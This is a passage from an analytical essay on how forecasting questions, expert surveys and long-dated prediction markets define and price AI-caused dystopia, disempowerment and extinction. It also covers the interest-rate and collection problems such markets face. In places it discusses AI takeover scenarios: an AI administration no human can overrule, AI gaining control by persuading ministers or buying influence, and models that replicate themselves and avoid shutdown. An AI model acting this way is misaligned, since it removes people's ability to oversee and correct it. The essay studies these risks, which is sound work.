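| All six | 0.0001% | 5% | 10% |

Correlated criteria tend to be met in the same futures, which makes "any one" less likely and "all six" far more likely. The probability of "two or more" changes the least in this example. This is some reason to prefer a rule like the one in the US question, since forecasters who disagree about how closely the criteria are linked will still give similar answers.

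The probability of each criterion is difficult to infer from the market price. The US market has traded at 26%, which would imply a chance of about 17% for each of the six criteria if they were equally likely and independent, or 26% if they always came true together. A forecaster therefore couldn't use this market to find out how likely Congress is to be shut down.

### A numerical threshold

Metaculus' *Will one government govern 80% of Earth's population and economy by 2100?* uses a numerical threshold in place of the idea of a world government. Its 145 forecasters put the chance at 6%, with a published range of 2% to 16.7%. No government is anywhere near 80%, and India, the most populous country, has about 18% of the world's people. Most futures would be easy to classify, because few are likely to end up so close to the threshold that the choice of population or GDP estimate would decide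 the outcome.

The threshold applies to population and economy together, which could exclude a form of domination that AI makes more plausible. A country that automated its industry before everyone else could produce 90% of the world's output with 5% of the world's people. It could then dictate terms to every other country without governing them, and the question would resolve no.

Whether the test society passes depends on facts unrelated to surveillance or human control. The question resolves no if the society is one country among many, and yes if it covers the whole world under a single government. But it would also resolve yes for a liberal world federation that people had joined by referendum. A harder case is a world of 190 countries, each with its own flag and parliament, in which the same AI system runs every administration. A resolver would have to decide whether that system is a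 government, which the 80% figure does not settle.

A second Metaculus question, *Will transformative AI result in a singleton (as opposed to a multipolar world)?* (2023), uses a broader term. Its forecast has stood at 50%, with a range of 17% to 74%, among 54 forecasters. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, so the 190 countries run by one system would probably qualify. The 6% and 50% forecasts could both be reasonable, because the singleton question presupposes transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, and is scheduled to resolve in 2050. Using either forecast as "the probability of a world government" would ignore most of the differences between the questions.

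### Visitors from 2023

Matthew Barnett's Manifold question *Will Earth be a utopia for humans in the year 2100?* defines utopia by how people from the past would judge it. The resolver imagines that 10,000 randomly selected adults from 2023 spend a year in the society of 2100 and then answer an anonymous survey. The society is a utopia if at least four-fifths of respondents would agree that it had all nine listed features. These include freedom from intrusive surveillance, an end to nearly all involuntary death and disease, people's ability to reshape their own minds safely, open debate about whether society has failed, and a safety net for everyone.

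Every large sub-unit of the society, such as a nation, must also meet the definition. Barnett explained in the comments that he wanted to rule out a future in which a third of the Earth is a dystopia and the rest isn't. The market had 43 traders and a price of 26%.

People's values may have changed by 2100, so Barnett fixes the standard at 2023 by choosing judges who grew up without an AI administration. He gives them a year to explore, with reliable answers to their questions and no one misleading them.

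The combining rule is demanding because four-fifths of the visitors must agree about all nine features. If 95% agreed about each feature and their doubts were unrelated, only 0.95⁹, or 63%, would agree about all nine, and the society would not meet the threshold. Under the same assumption, about 97.6% would have to agree about each feature to meet it. The required percentage falls as the objections overlap more, reaching 80% if the same visitors object to every feature.

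The test society would almost certainly fail because of the surveillance, but none of the nine features concerns who governs. If the surveillance were removed and people had the medicine and mind-altering technology that Barnett describes, the visitors could report a utopia even though no human could overrule the AI administration. The closest requirement to self-government is that some humans must be "relatively free", with something like citizenship as people understood it in 2023. A resolver might or might not take citizenship to include a right to change the government.

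This question would resolve no if humanity went extinct, but also if the world stayed much like today's, with people still dying of disease against their will, so a no doesn't necessarily mean dystopia. The 26% for utopia therefore leaves 74% for everything from mild disappointment to catastrophe.

The visitors are hypothetical, so the resolver has to guess what they would say, using any available evidence. This can include simulations of people from 2023, as long as the simulated people are not significantly harmed. Barnett also allows the resolver to replace any clearly flawed part of the definition with wording that better reflects a humane and free utopia. This would let a sensible resolver add the missing requirement of human control, but it also makes a trade today partly a bet on how the resolver will rewrite the question.

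### A poll in 2100

Isaac King plans to resolve his Manifold question, *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe…*, by polling experts in 2100. He would ask them what probability people in 2023 should have given to smarter-than-human AI causing humanity's extinction, or a fate worse than extinction, before 2075. The poll would include philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals, superintelligences and anyone or anything else that could reasonably be called an expert. "Humanity" includes non-biological successors if people became them voluntarily. If King isn't alive to run the poll, whoever is in charge should run it as he would have.

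The market's 17 traders put it at 38%. The wording suggests that King will settle the market at the experts' number. If so, 38% is the traders' guess at that number, not their estimate of the chance of extinction.

One trader expected enormous hindsight bias, since the poll can take place only if humanity has survived. Suppose the right estimate in 2023 was 40%, but survivors later put it at 5% because no catastrophe happened. A trader who knew both figures should bet on 5%, because the market would settle near that number if it settled at all. Someone replied that people have managed to estimate the risk of the Cuban Missile Crisis without enormous hindsight bias. But historians of the crisis have records of decisions that nearly led to war. The experts polled in 2100 might have similar records of AI accidents, or they might have no evidence except humanity's survival.

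King's poll wouldn't detect the test society, because its people are not extinct and, for most of them, life there is not worse than extinction. A question writer could instead ask the experts of 2100 whether humans still govern themselves. But in the test society, the AI administration might qualify as one of those experts, and it could monitor the others as they answered.

Other markets rely on future opinion with even less procedure. Manifold's *Will the majority of longtermist predictions made before 2030…* resolves yes if credible historians, philosophers or analysts agree by 2100 that most of these predictions were directionally correct. Longtermists believe that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The market's seven traders put the probability at 32%. Another Manifold market, about what people in 2100 will call the current era, resolves according to the judgement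 of "whoever's in charge of this market in 2100".

### The same five worlds at different prices

Several sites and resolvers use the same five worlds, so comparing their forecasts might show how much the wording matters. The table shows forecasts at different times, in per cent. Within each question, the rows run from earlier to later, an order inferred from the number of participants, which doesn't fall.

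| Question and number of participants | AI-Fizzle | Futurama | AI-Dystopia | Singularia | Paperclipalypse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2050, 195 | 29.5 | 30.8 | 19.2 | 12.8 | 7.7 |
| Metaculus, 2050, 230 | 11.8 | 27.1 | 24.7 | 20 | 16.5 |
| Manifold, 2150, creator resolves, 44 | 5 | 18 | 31 | 23 | 22 |
| Manifold, 2150, creator resolves, 51 | 20 | 22 | 9 | 33 | 16 |
| Manifold, 2150, creator resolves, 55 | 0.7 | 38 | 18 | 34 | 9 |
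| Manifold, 2150, creator resolves, 69 | 6 | 36 | 9 | 19 | 30 |
| Manifold, 2150, moderators resolve, 73 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 43 | 7 |
| Manifold, 2150, moderators resolve, 77 | 10 | 36 | 9 | 38 | 7 |

On Metaculus, the probability of AI-Fizzle fell by more than half between the two rows. The probability of AI-Dystopia rose, and was still 24.4% with 245 forecasters. It has been far less steady in the Manifold market, which its creator settles. There it started at 31%, fell to 9%, rose to 18% and fell to 9% again.

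Very little trading produced these swings. While AI-Dystopia fell from 31% to 9%, the total traded in the market rose by only 620 mana, from 2,655 to 3,275. Manifold was offering new users 1,000 mana, so one newcomer could have made all those trades. The US dictatorship market has had even less trading. According to Manifold, it stood at 27% after 271 mana of trading, at 31% after another 10 mana, and at 26% after 12 more. In the market on the year 3000, eight of the twelve options stood at exactly 3%, which suggests that traders had hardly considered them.

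Manifold's deadline is also a century later, which should favour Singularia and Paperclipalypse, since both require superintelligence. Together they had 36.5% in the later Metaculus row, compared with 49% in the latest creator-settled row and 45% in the latest moderator-settled one. The difference is in the expected direction, but the prices are too unstable for it to be strong evidence that forecasters were thinking about the date.

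Manifold's own two markets both run until 2150, so the deadline can't explain why Paperclipalypse was at 30% in one and 7% in the other. One trader noticed that the markets were near-duplicates and suggested a trade for anyone who "cares about arbitrage in 120 years", which would mean buying Paperclipalypse at 7% and betting against it at 30%. The gap could reflect different expectations about the resolvers, or too few people willing to make that trade. The prices alone don't show which explanation is right. The rows also come from different dates, and opinions about AI may have changed in between.

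Forecasts of what looks like the same event can contradict each other, even on a single site. In January 2024, Astral Codex Ten pointed out that Metaculus forecasters gave Paperclipalypse an 11% chance by 2050 but human extinction from any cause only a 1.5% chance by 2100. If Paperclipalypse requires extinction, it can't be the more likely of the two. The column's guess was that different people had answered the two questions. The gap later widened, with Paperclipalypse at 16.5% and the extinction question, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), at 1% with about 1,800 forecasters.

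Another possible reason is that the probabilities of the five options must add up to 100%. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe that leaves survivors has no matching option and may choose Paperclipalypse as the nearest. This could matter a lot. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson recalls giving about 2% to the classic scenario of an AI that destroys humanity in pursuit of something like paperclips, but he gives a much higher probability to an existential catastrophe in which AI is one of the causes. He also doubts that people know what should count as "AI doom".

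## How the definition changes experts' forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute gave the same people several definitions in a small study of AI risk. This is more informative than comparing prices across sites, which can't show how much a definition matters because the traders, dates and resolvers change along with the wording. In a second study, the institute turned one kind of disempowerment into a list of numerical thresholds.

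### Several catastrophes, one set of forecasters

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Eleven were "sceptics", including nine superforecasters who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 in the earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The other eleven were "concerned" AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. In April and May 2023, participants read background material, debated on a forum and met in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. Because the organisers chose people for their disagreement, the forecasts don't represent expert opinion, but they show how the same people respond to different definitions.

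The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. Any of three things would count:

- humanity goes extinct;
- world GDP stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years, starting before 2100;
- the human population stays below 1 million for at least a million years, starting before 2100.

During the project, the concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, so two months of argument hardly changed the disagreement.

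Nobody scoring these forecasts could confirm that the million-year clauses had been met. If a collapse began in 2090, the resolver would have to wait until the year 1,002,090 to resolve the question as yes, and extinction would leave nobody to resolve it. A no is easier to confirm, because someone in 2100 could check that output and population were above the thresholds. Metaculus warns about the opposite problem, where a question has no clear way to resolve no. The definition also relies on a panel to decide what AI caused. The panel is a group of researchers employed by the project's funder in 2023, the youngest of whom would be about 100 years old in 2100. More than 80% of them would have to believe that the catastrophe wouldn't have happened without AI developments after 2022.

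Details of the definition affected at least one forecast. A sceptic who started at 0.1% moved up to 0.3%, partly after noticing that a disaster in this century could count even if the last people died in 2120 or 2220. The same person later moved down to 0.2%, partly after working out that an economy below $1 trillion implied the deaths of at least 85% of the population.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about less extreme events, including AI causing the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within five years. A later survey, suggested by a participant, covered six bad outcomes. Three were forms of extinction: people use AI to cause it, AI causes it intentionally, or AI causes it by accident. In the fourth, the population falls below half its 2023 level. In the last two, human well-being falls below 4 out of 10, either because people use AI to do great harm or because AI lowers well-being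 without human direction.

| Event caused by AI | Deadline | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 |
| Over 60% of people die within five years | 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of the six bad outcomes | 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Any of the six bad outcomes | 3023 | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

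The two groups nearly agree in the last row, but both the definition and the deadline changed between the first row and the last, so neither change alone can be credited with the convergence. The rows in between help only a little, because the answer depends on how disagreement is measured. The wider definition accounts for most of the fall in the ratio between the groups' forecasts, reducing it from 167 to 4.6 before the deadline changed. But it widened the gap in percentage points, which only the longer deadline narrowed. Separating the two effects properly would also require forecasts of existential catastrophe alone by 3023, which the survey does not include.

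The gap between the 40% and 30% also depends on which set of answers one uses. Those figures come from the median forecasts that none of the six outcomes would happen in the next thousand years, which were 60% and 70%. Participants also gave separate forecasts for shorter periods. The sceptics' medians were 7.6% before 2100, 12% for the following century and 20% for the rest of the millennium. These add up to 39.6%, compared with 39% for the concerned group, although medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole.

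### What the groups agreed about

The six outcomes differ greatly, and the groups worried about different ones. The concerned group's highest median was 12%, for AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100, while the sceptics gave that outcome 0.02%. The sceptics' highest median was 4%, for low well-being caused by people using AI, such as the survey's example of a "global surveillance dystopian state". The concerned group gave this 2%. The sceptics also gave a higher probability to AI lowering well-being without human direction, 2.5% compared with the concerned group's 1%.

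The people who were less worried about AI overall thought a surveillance dystopia was about twice as likely as the more worried group did. A reader who saw only the combined forecasts of 35% and 7.6% would probably have guessed the reverse. Combining several outcomes into one question can hide this kind of disagreement.

A well-being score below 4 is one of the few numerical definitions of dystopia. The survey uses the median country's score in the *World Happiness Report*, which publishes people's average ratings of their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. In 2020–2022 the median country was Bolivia, at about 5.7. A resolver could settle the question from a published table if the report still existed and people felt free to answer honestly.

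The prosperous society described earlier, in which AI watches everyone and nobody can overrule the AI administration, would probably not count. Its residents might rate their lives at 7, which would put it in the survey's category for widely deployed AI and well-being between 4 and 8. The sceptics gave that category 25.5% and the concerned group 10%. Using the median country is also a problem because it counts every country equally, so a dystopia covering China, India and the United States might not change the score if life elsewhere was good.

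### When AI becomes the main force

One question came closer to disempowerment. It asked participants in what year, if ever, they expected to agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future" and was at least as dominant over people as people were over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "Never".

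Both the sceptics and the concerned group gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, so their expectations about technical progress don't explain the 405-year gap. But the sceptics thought that the remaining tasks could keep people important for a long time, and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20.4% chance that such AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

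Some participants didn't think displacement would necessarily be bad. This may explain why the concerned group's median forecast for any of the six bad outcomes by 2100 was only 35%, even though its median year for displacement was 2045, which suggests at least an even chance of displacement by then. If these medians roughly describe the same people, they give a substantial probability to futures in which AI holds most of the power but people are alive and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues' definition would probably count many of those futures as disempowerment. The concerned group's probability of "AI disempowerment by 2100" could therefore be 20%, 35% or more than 50%, depending on which of the study's questions is used to represent it.

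The question about displacement has no rule for a society that chooses to follow AI advice, or for people who gradually merge with AI. Some sceptics expected such a merger and noted that it wouldn't fit the study's criteria. The question also relies on participants to judge their own answers, but they are unlikely to be alive in 2450.

### Measuring the value of an indicator

Both studies looked for nearer-term questions that could serve as indicators of the distant outcome. They ranked these questions by value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects to learn about the distant outcome from each answer.

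The calculation uses the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule based on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Let *U* be the ultimate event, such as extinction by 2100, and *C* the indicator. Then

VOI = P(*C*) × D(P(*U*|*C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × D(P(*U*|not *C*), P(*U*))

where P(*U*|*C*) is the probability of *U* if the indicator happens, and

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

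D is the average improvement in score from changing a forecast from *p* to *q*, if *q* is the right probability. The formula weights the improvement in each case by the probability of that case. An event that would greatly change someone's mind can still have a low value if they think it almost certainly won't happen.

Suppose a forecaster puts existential catastrophe at 25%. There is an encouraging event that they think has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, they will lower their forecast to 6.1%, and if it doesn't, they will raise it to 29.7%. D is about 0.125 in the first case and 0.0057 in the second, so

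VOI = 0.2 × 0.125 + 0.8 × 0.0057 ≈ 0.030

For comparison, an oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth

−0.25 ln 0.25 − 0.75 ln 0.75 ≈ 0.562

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate their results with the case of an indicator that has about 5% of the maximum value. When they took each person's most informative question resolving by 2030, the median value was 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. Even a forecaster's best indicator therefore typically left most of the uncertainty unresolved.

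The indicators did little to settle the disagreement between the groups either. One of the best was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5.

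### Five thresholds for disempowerment

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better indicators by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that person's forecast of AI-caused extinction. They defined extinction as a population below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause, which is much easier to check than a million-year collapse. They wrote 75 questions from the interviews, and eight superforecasters forecast the answers and estimated how each answer would change their forecasts of extinction.

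One of these questions concerned an "administrative disempowerment warning shot" by 2030. Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* is a lightly edited copy. It resolves yes if AI systems do any one of the following in a single country:

1. keep at least 1% of the population from all or a non-trivial part of their financial assets for a year or more, or keep domestic owners from assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP for as long;
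2. prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election;
3. restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months, for example through travel bans or by revoking passports;
4. restrict access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for more than 10% of the population for at least three months;
5. legally restrict more than 5% of citizens from some type or area of housing or employment for at least a year.

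The question scored 3.55% of the maximum value of information, averaged over the superforecasters. The only question that scored higher, at 6.34%, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. McCaslin and colleagues also scored ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms, and the highest score was 0.28%. This is good evidence that interviews can produce questions that forecasters find more informative, though a sample of eight is small. But the 3.55% measures what forecasters would learn about extinction from the event, not how well the five thresholds represent disempowerment. A forecaster interested in a peaceful loss of control might value the question quite differently.

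An ordinary bank-fraud filter could meet the first threshold. According to the question's notes, UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 for reasons linked to possible financial crime. The UK had about 67 million people, so if each account had belonged to a different person, more than 1% of the population would have lost access to at least one account. The main protection against a false alarm is the requirement that the freeze last a year. But in a country of 400,000 people, an overcautious filter and a slow appeals process would need to affect only 4,000 customers. The criteria also don't define an AI system or specify whether one is responsible when software flags an account and a bank employee approves the freeze.

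The internet threshold could be even easier to meet. A government might require social networks to estimate users' ages with AI and exclude everyone under 16. Children under 16 make up more than 10% of the population in many countries, so a popular child-protection law could count as administrative disempowerment. An authoritarian government could also meet several thresholds by using AI to cancel dissidents' passports and block their accounts. This would be a serious warning sign of automated repression, but human officials would still be in charge.

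A quiet takeover, however, could happen without meeting any of the five criteria. In the test society, everyone can vote, travel, use a bank account and go online, but nobody can overrule the administration. An AI system that gained control by persuading ministers or buying influence would have little reason to stop 5% of the population from voting.

A Manifold trader objected that the criteria are "pretty far away from what I suspect most people would intuitively consider" administrative disempowerment. The trader associated the phrase with AI taking over a national government through manipulation, blackmail, wealth or deadly force. The objection is right about the title, which leaves out that McCaslin and colleagues called the event a "warning shot", meaning a sign of something worse. Someone who sees only the title and the price of 34% could easily think that traders put the chance of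 an AI takeover by 2030 at about one in three.

### Which way an indicator points

Even a carefully defined indicator can be hard to use if people disagree about whether it is good or bad news. A companion market, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human…*, estimates the chance of the population falling below 5,000. It gives 34% if administrative disempowerment happens by 2030 and 8% if it doesn't. Combined with the 34% chance of the event itself, these prices imply an overall chance of about 17%:

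0.34 × 34% + 0.66 × 8% ≈ 17%

But the same market gives 13% if revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, doubles every two years until 2030, and 5% if it doesn't. The overall chance should lie between those two figures. The prices are inconsistent, probably because very few people have traded, so they are little help in judging how informative the indicator is.

The experts in *Conditional Trees* also thought that extinction would be more likely if the warning shot occurred. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why, since a frightening event might persuade governments to act. The institute warned that only four to six experts had answered each question of this kind. It suggested that they might have expected administrative disempowerment to provoke too weak a response or to be hard to recover from.

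The participants in *Roots of Disagreement* had similar trouble with a question about two AI disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. When the concerned group spent about ten minutes on the question, the event looked like one of the strongest signs of danger. After about an hour, with some clarifications to the wording, the median participant said the event would lower their forecast. Individual answers still ranged from a 6% to a 90% chance of catastrophe.

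They also disagreed about how rapid economic growth would affect the risk. Karger and colleagues had proposed such growth as one link in their chain of indicators, defining it as world GDP rising 15% above its previous peak in a single year by 2070. Ten participants thought this would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. One concerned participant would put the risk at 60% if it happened and 13.9% if it didn't, while another would put it at 1% and 19.8%.

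Part of this second disagreement came from the resolution criteria, which exclude goods and services produced by AI that humans don't control. The participant who would go to 1% reasoned that a yes would therefore mean people had learned to control very powerful systems. The one who would go to 60% thought that AI capable of such growth would have a lot in common with AI capable of ending the world. A question that counted all production might have changed the first participant's answer completely, even with the same title and 15% threshold.

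### Three ways to ask about extinction or disempowerment

The research group AI Impacts tested wording on a much larger sample. Its 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, covered 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It gave different respondents one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

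| Cause and period in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no deadline | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of advanced AI is one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so its probability can't be higher than the probability for all AI advances. But the median for loss of control was twice as high. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the two groups' medians are inconsistent. Respondents may have found the danger easier to imagine when the question named a mechanism. They also tend to give round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a modest change in opinion can double the median, whereas the means differ by only about a fifth.

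The 100-year limit did not change the median and lowered the mean by less than two percentage points. Perhaps most respondents expected any such outcome within a century, or perhaps they paid little attention to the limit. Both explanations fit the answers.

All three versions of the question combine disempowerment with extinction. Respondents had to decide what kind of disempowerment would be as permanent and severe as extinction, and some may have thought only about extinction because it was easier to picture. A researcher who expected AI to run a rich and peaceful world could answer 1% or 90%, depending on whether they considered that future severe enough to count. The survey's 5% is therefore hard to use as a forecast of disempowerment.

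## Trading today on a contract that pays in 2100

Unlike a survey respondent, who only has to state a probability for 2100, a trader has to put up money and leave it there until the contract pays. The price therefore depends on the length of the wait as well as on what traders believe.

### Prices that nobody gains by correcting

Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI has brought about a dystopia by 2100. Everyone agrees that the chance is 10%, and money invested elsewhere earns 4% a year. Over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, a dollar invested at 4% grows to about $18.20. A dollar promised for 2100 is therefore worth 1/18.2 of a dollar today, or 5.5 cents.

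A YES share pays that dollar with a probability of 10%, so a buyer should pay at most 0.55 cents for it. A NO share pays with a probability of 90%, so it is worth at most 4.9 cents. The prices of the two shares add up to a dollar, so NO costs 4.9 cents or less only when YES costs at least 95.1 cents. If YES costs between about 0.6 and 95 cents, buyers of either share would do better to invest elsewhere. YES could therefore trade at 60 cents for years even if every trader knew that the right probability was 10%.

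The general result comes from Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, a study of how waiting affects prices. Let *q* be the trader's probability, *p* the price of a YES share, and *b* the amount to which a dollar invested elsewhere grows by the time the contract pays. The trader neither buys nor sells if

1 − (1 − *p*)*b* < *q* < *pb*

Solving for the price gives the range that nobody gains by correcting:

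*q*/*b* < *p* < 1 − (1 − *q*)/*b*

The width of this range is 1 − 1/*b*, whatever the probability is. In the table, the probability is always 10% and the return is always 4%, and only the date changes.

| Contract pays in | Value today of $1 | Lowest price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 96 cents | 9.6% | 13.5% |
| 2036 | 68 cents | 6.8% | 39% |
| 2050 | 39 cents | 3.9% | 65% |
| 2100 | 5.5 cents | 0.55% | 95.1% |
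| 2150 | 0.8 cents | 0.08% | 99.3% |

If money earns 4% a year elsewhere, even complete disagreement isn't enough to produce a trade on a contract that pays in 74 years. One YES share and one NO share together cost a dollar. Someone certain of dystopia would pay no more than 5.5 cents for the YES share, and someone certain there will be none would pay the same for the NO share, so the exchange would collect 11 cents of the dollar it needs. A trade requires the YES buyer's probability of dystopia to exceed the NO buyer's by at least *b* − 1, where *b* is what a dollar invested today would grow to by the payout date. This is impossible once *b* is greater than 2, which takes just under 18 years at 4%.

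These results assume that the money in a position earns nothing, that traders can't sell before 2100, and that they care only about their expected profit. None of these assumptions holds fully in real markets.

### Interest and loans

If an exchange paid 4% on the money in every position, traders would lose nothing by waiting, and the range would shrink to a single price, 10%. Kalshi pays US users with an average balance of at least $250 3.50% a year on cash and open positions. Polymarket pays a 4% "holding reward" on positions in selected markets.

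A small shortfall in the interest rate matters a great deal over 74 years. Let *i* be the exchange's interest rate and *r* the return available elsewhere, and assume that the price stays where it is and traders reinvest their interest at *r*. Then *b* in the formula becomes

*b* − (*i*/*r*)(*b* − 1)

With *i* at 3.5% and *r* at 4%, this comes to 3.15 instead of 18.2, and the range is 3.2% to 71%. For someone who could earn 10% a year in the stock market, the range still covers almost every possible price.

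Today's rates are not guaranteed to last until 2100. Kalshi launched its scheme at 4.05%. The rate was down to 3.25% in February 2026 (Maresca, 2026, *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*) and has since risen to 3.50%. Polymarket funds its reward from its own treasury and reserves the right to change the rate or limit the total. Both companies also calculate interest on the current value of a position. As Maresca points out, a trader who spends $500 on shares that then halve in price earns interest on $250.

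A site could instead lend traders the money. Someone who buys $10 of NO shares and borrows $9 against them without interest ties up only $1 of their own money. But the lender bears the cost of waiting. A site that issues its own play money can lend it at no cost, while a real-money exchange would have to raise the dollars and recover them from people who had lost their bets.

### Selling before 2100

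Most traders don't plan to hold a share for 74 years. If they can sell it in a year, they care about next year's price. When they expect that price to be 10%, today's must lie between 9.6% and 13.5%, as in the table's first row. If they expect 60%, the same calculation puts today's price between 58% and 62%. Because traders can resell, today's price depends on what they expect other traders to pay, so a mistaken price can last as long as everyone expects it to.

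The true outcome in 2100 only loosely constrains today's price. It limits the price in 2099, which limits the price in 2098, and so on back to the present. But each year adds a little room for error, and after 74 such steps the range is back to the original 0.55% to 95.1%.

A chain of shorter markets would make the resale explicit. The first market would pay in 2031 according to the price of a second, which would pay in 2036 according to the price of a third, and the last would pay on what had happened by 2100. Each trader would wait five years at most. Markets that pay on their own final price lack this last link to actual events. At 4% a year, a five-year market expected to pay out at 10% can trade anywhere from 8.2% to 26%, and the slack accumulates over the fifteen markets in the same way. The chain would keep more people trading, since few will wait for 2100, but its accuracy would depend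 on fifteen successive groups of traders, each trusting the next to price sensibly.

### Collecting in a bad future

The winner of a bet on catastrophe may be dead, dispossessed or unable to spend the money. If *c* is the chance that a YES holder can collect after a YES outcome, a YES share is worth

*c* × *q*/*b*

The value of a NO share doesn't change, because its holder collects if the catastrophe doesn't happen. The table shows three events that each have a 10% chance of occurring by 2100. The 30% for dystopia is only an illustration.

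| Event | Chance of collecting | Price range, no interest | Price range if interest covers the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless to the winner | 100% | 0.55% to 95.1% | 10% |
| Dystopia | 30% | 0.16% to 95.1% | 3% to 10% |
| Extinction | 0% | 0% to 95.1% | 0% to 10% |

The last column shows the collection problem on its own. If the price of the dystopia contract rises above 10%, people can profit by buying NO, but if it falls to 4%, nobody profits by buying YES. The low price therefore goes uncorrected, which biases the market towards understating the risk of dystopia.

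The bias has no limit for extinction, because even someone certain that humanity will die out would pay nothing for a YES share. A price near zero is therefore compatible with any opinion about the risk. Someone certain of dystopia would still pay up to 30 cents, so the price of a dystopia contract can weakly reflect pessimists' beliefs.

If everyone knew that the chance of collecting was 30%, a reader could divide a price of 3 cents by 0.3 to get a probability of 10%. But the chance of collecting depends on the dystopia. It would be close to zero under a regime that confiscated savings. In Kulveit and colleagues' relative disempowerment, where people are rich but have lost their influence, winners might collect in full. In a future of mass unemployment, a dollar could be worth more to the winner than it is today, so someone afraid of losing their job might pay more than 10 cents for YES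 as insurance. Two equally likely dystopias could therefore trade at very different prices, with the more violent one looking less likely.

A chain of markets helps only partly. Someone who bought YES in 2026 could sell at a profit in 2031, while still alive and free, if the danger had become more obvious. But a trader in the last market would pay nothing for a YES share on extinction, because they could never collect on it. Anyone who foresaw that would pay nothing in the market before it, and so on back to the first. The chain works only if later traders set prices by how likely they think the outcome is instead of by what they could collect.

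Play-money sites have the same problem with lower stakes. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists several Manifold markets on extinction, and a reader replied that many of them were effectively "mana-weighted polls", since traders couldn't benefit from betting YES. Such polls can still be informative, but people who know more can't profit by correcting them.

### Bets paid in advance

*Betting on bad futures* summarises a way to bet on the apocalypse that the economist Garett Jones suggested in 2012. The optimist pays the pessimist now, so that a pessimist who turns out to be right gets the money before the world ends. If the world survives, the pessimist repays a larger sum.

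*My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms of the best-known example. In early 2017 Caplan paid $100 to Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that AI will soon destroy the world. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" on that date. He also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI system under their control. A third party may judge ambiguous cases, both men's heirs can inherit the bet, and there is a fallback in case the official price index becomes useless.

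The implied probability depends on what else the money could have earned. Doubling it in 13 years takes a return of 5.5% a year after inflation, and Caplan regards the bet mainly as one that real interest rates will stay below that. If money elsewhere earns 2% after inflation, the two sides break even at a 35% chance of the world ending:

1 − 1.02¹³/2 ≈ 0.35

At a 4% interest rate, they break even at a probability of 17%. Profit may not have been Yudkowsky's only motive. He asked Caplan to announce that the bet was an attempt to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets to keep the world intact.

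In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan reports paying $250 to Greg Colburn, who will repay $500 plus inflation if the world survives to the same date. The wait is less than four years, so the break-even probability of the world ending is between 46% and 50%, again assuming a 2% return. Nobody else had taken up the offer in the intervening nine years.

Prepayment requires trusting the pessimist to repay, which is much harder over 74 years. If both sides put the risk at 10% and money earns 4% a year, a pessimist who receives $100 today should owe about $2,020 in 2100. To guarantee repayment, the pessimist would have to set aside $111 now, which is more than the optimist paid, so a fully secured bet would leave the pessimist with no extra money to spend in the meantime. Without that security, the optimist would be making a loan that the pessimist's heirs, who may never have heard of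 it, would have to repay.

These bets can't price dystopia. If AI had put everyone under permanent surveillance by 2030, Yudkowsky would still owe the $200. Two people could write a similar bet about dystopia, but they would later have to agree on whether they were living in one, and the pessimist would have a financial reason to judge that they were.

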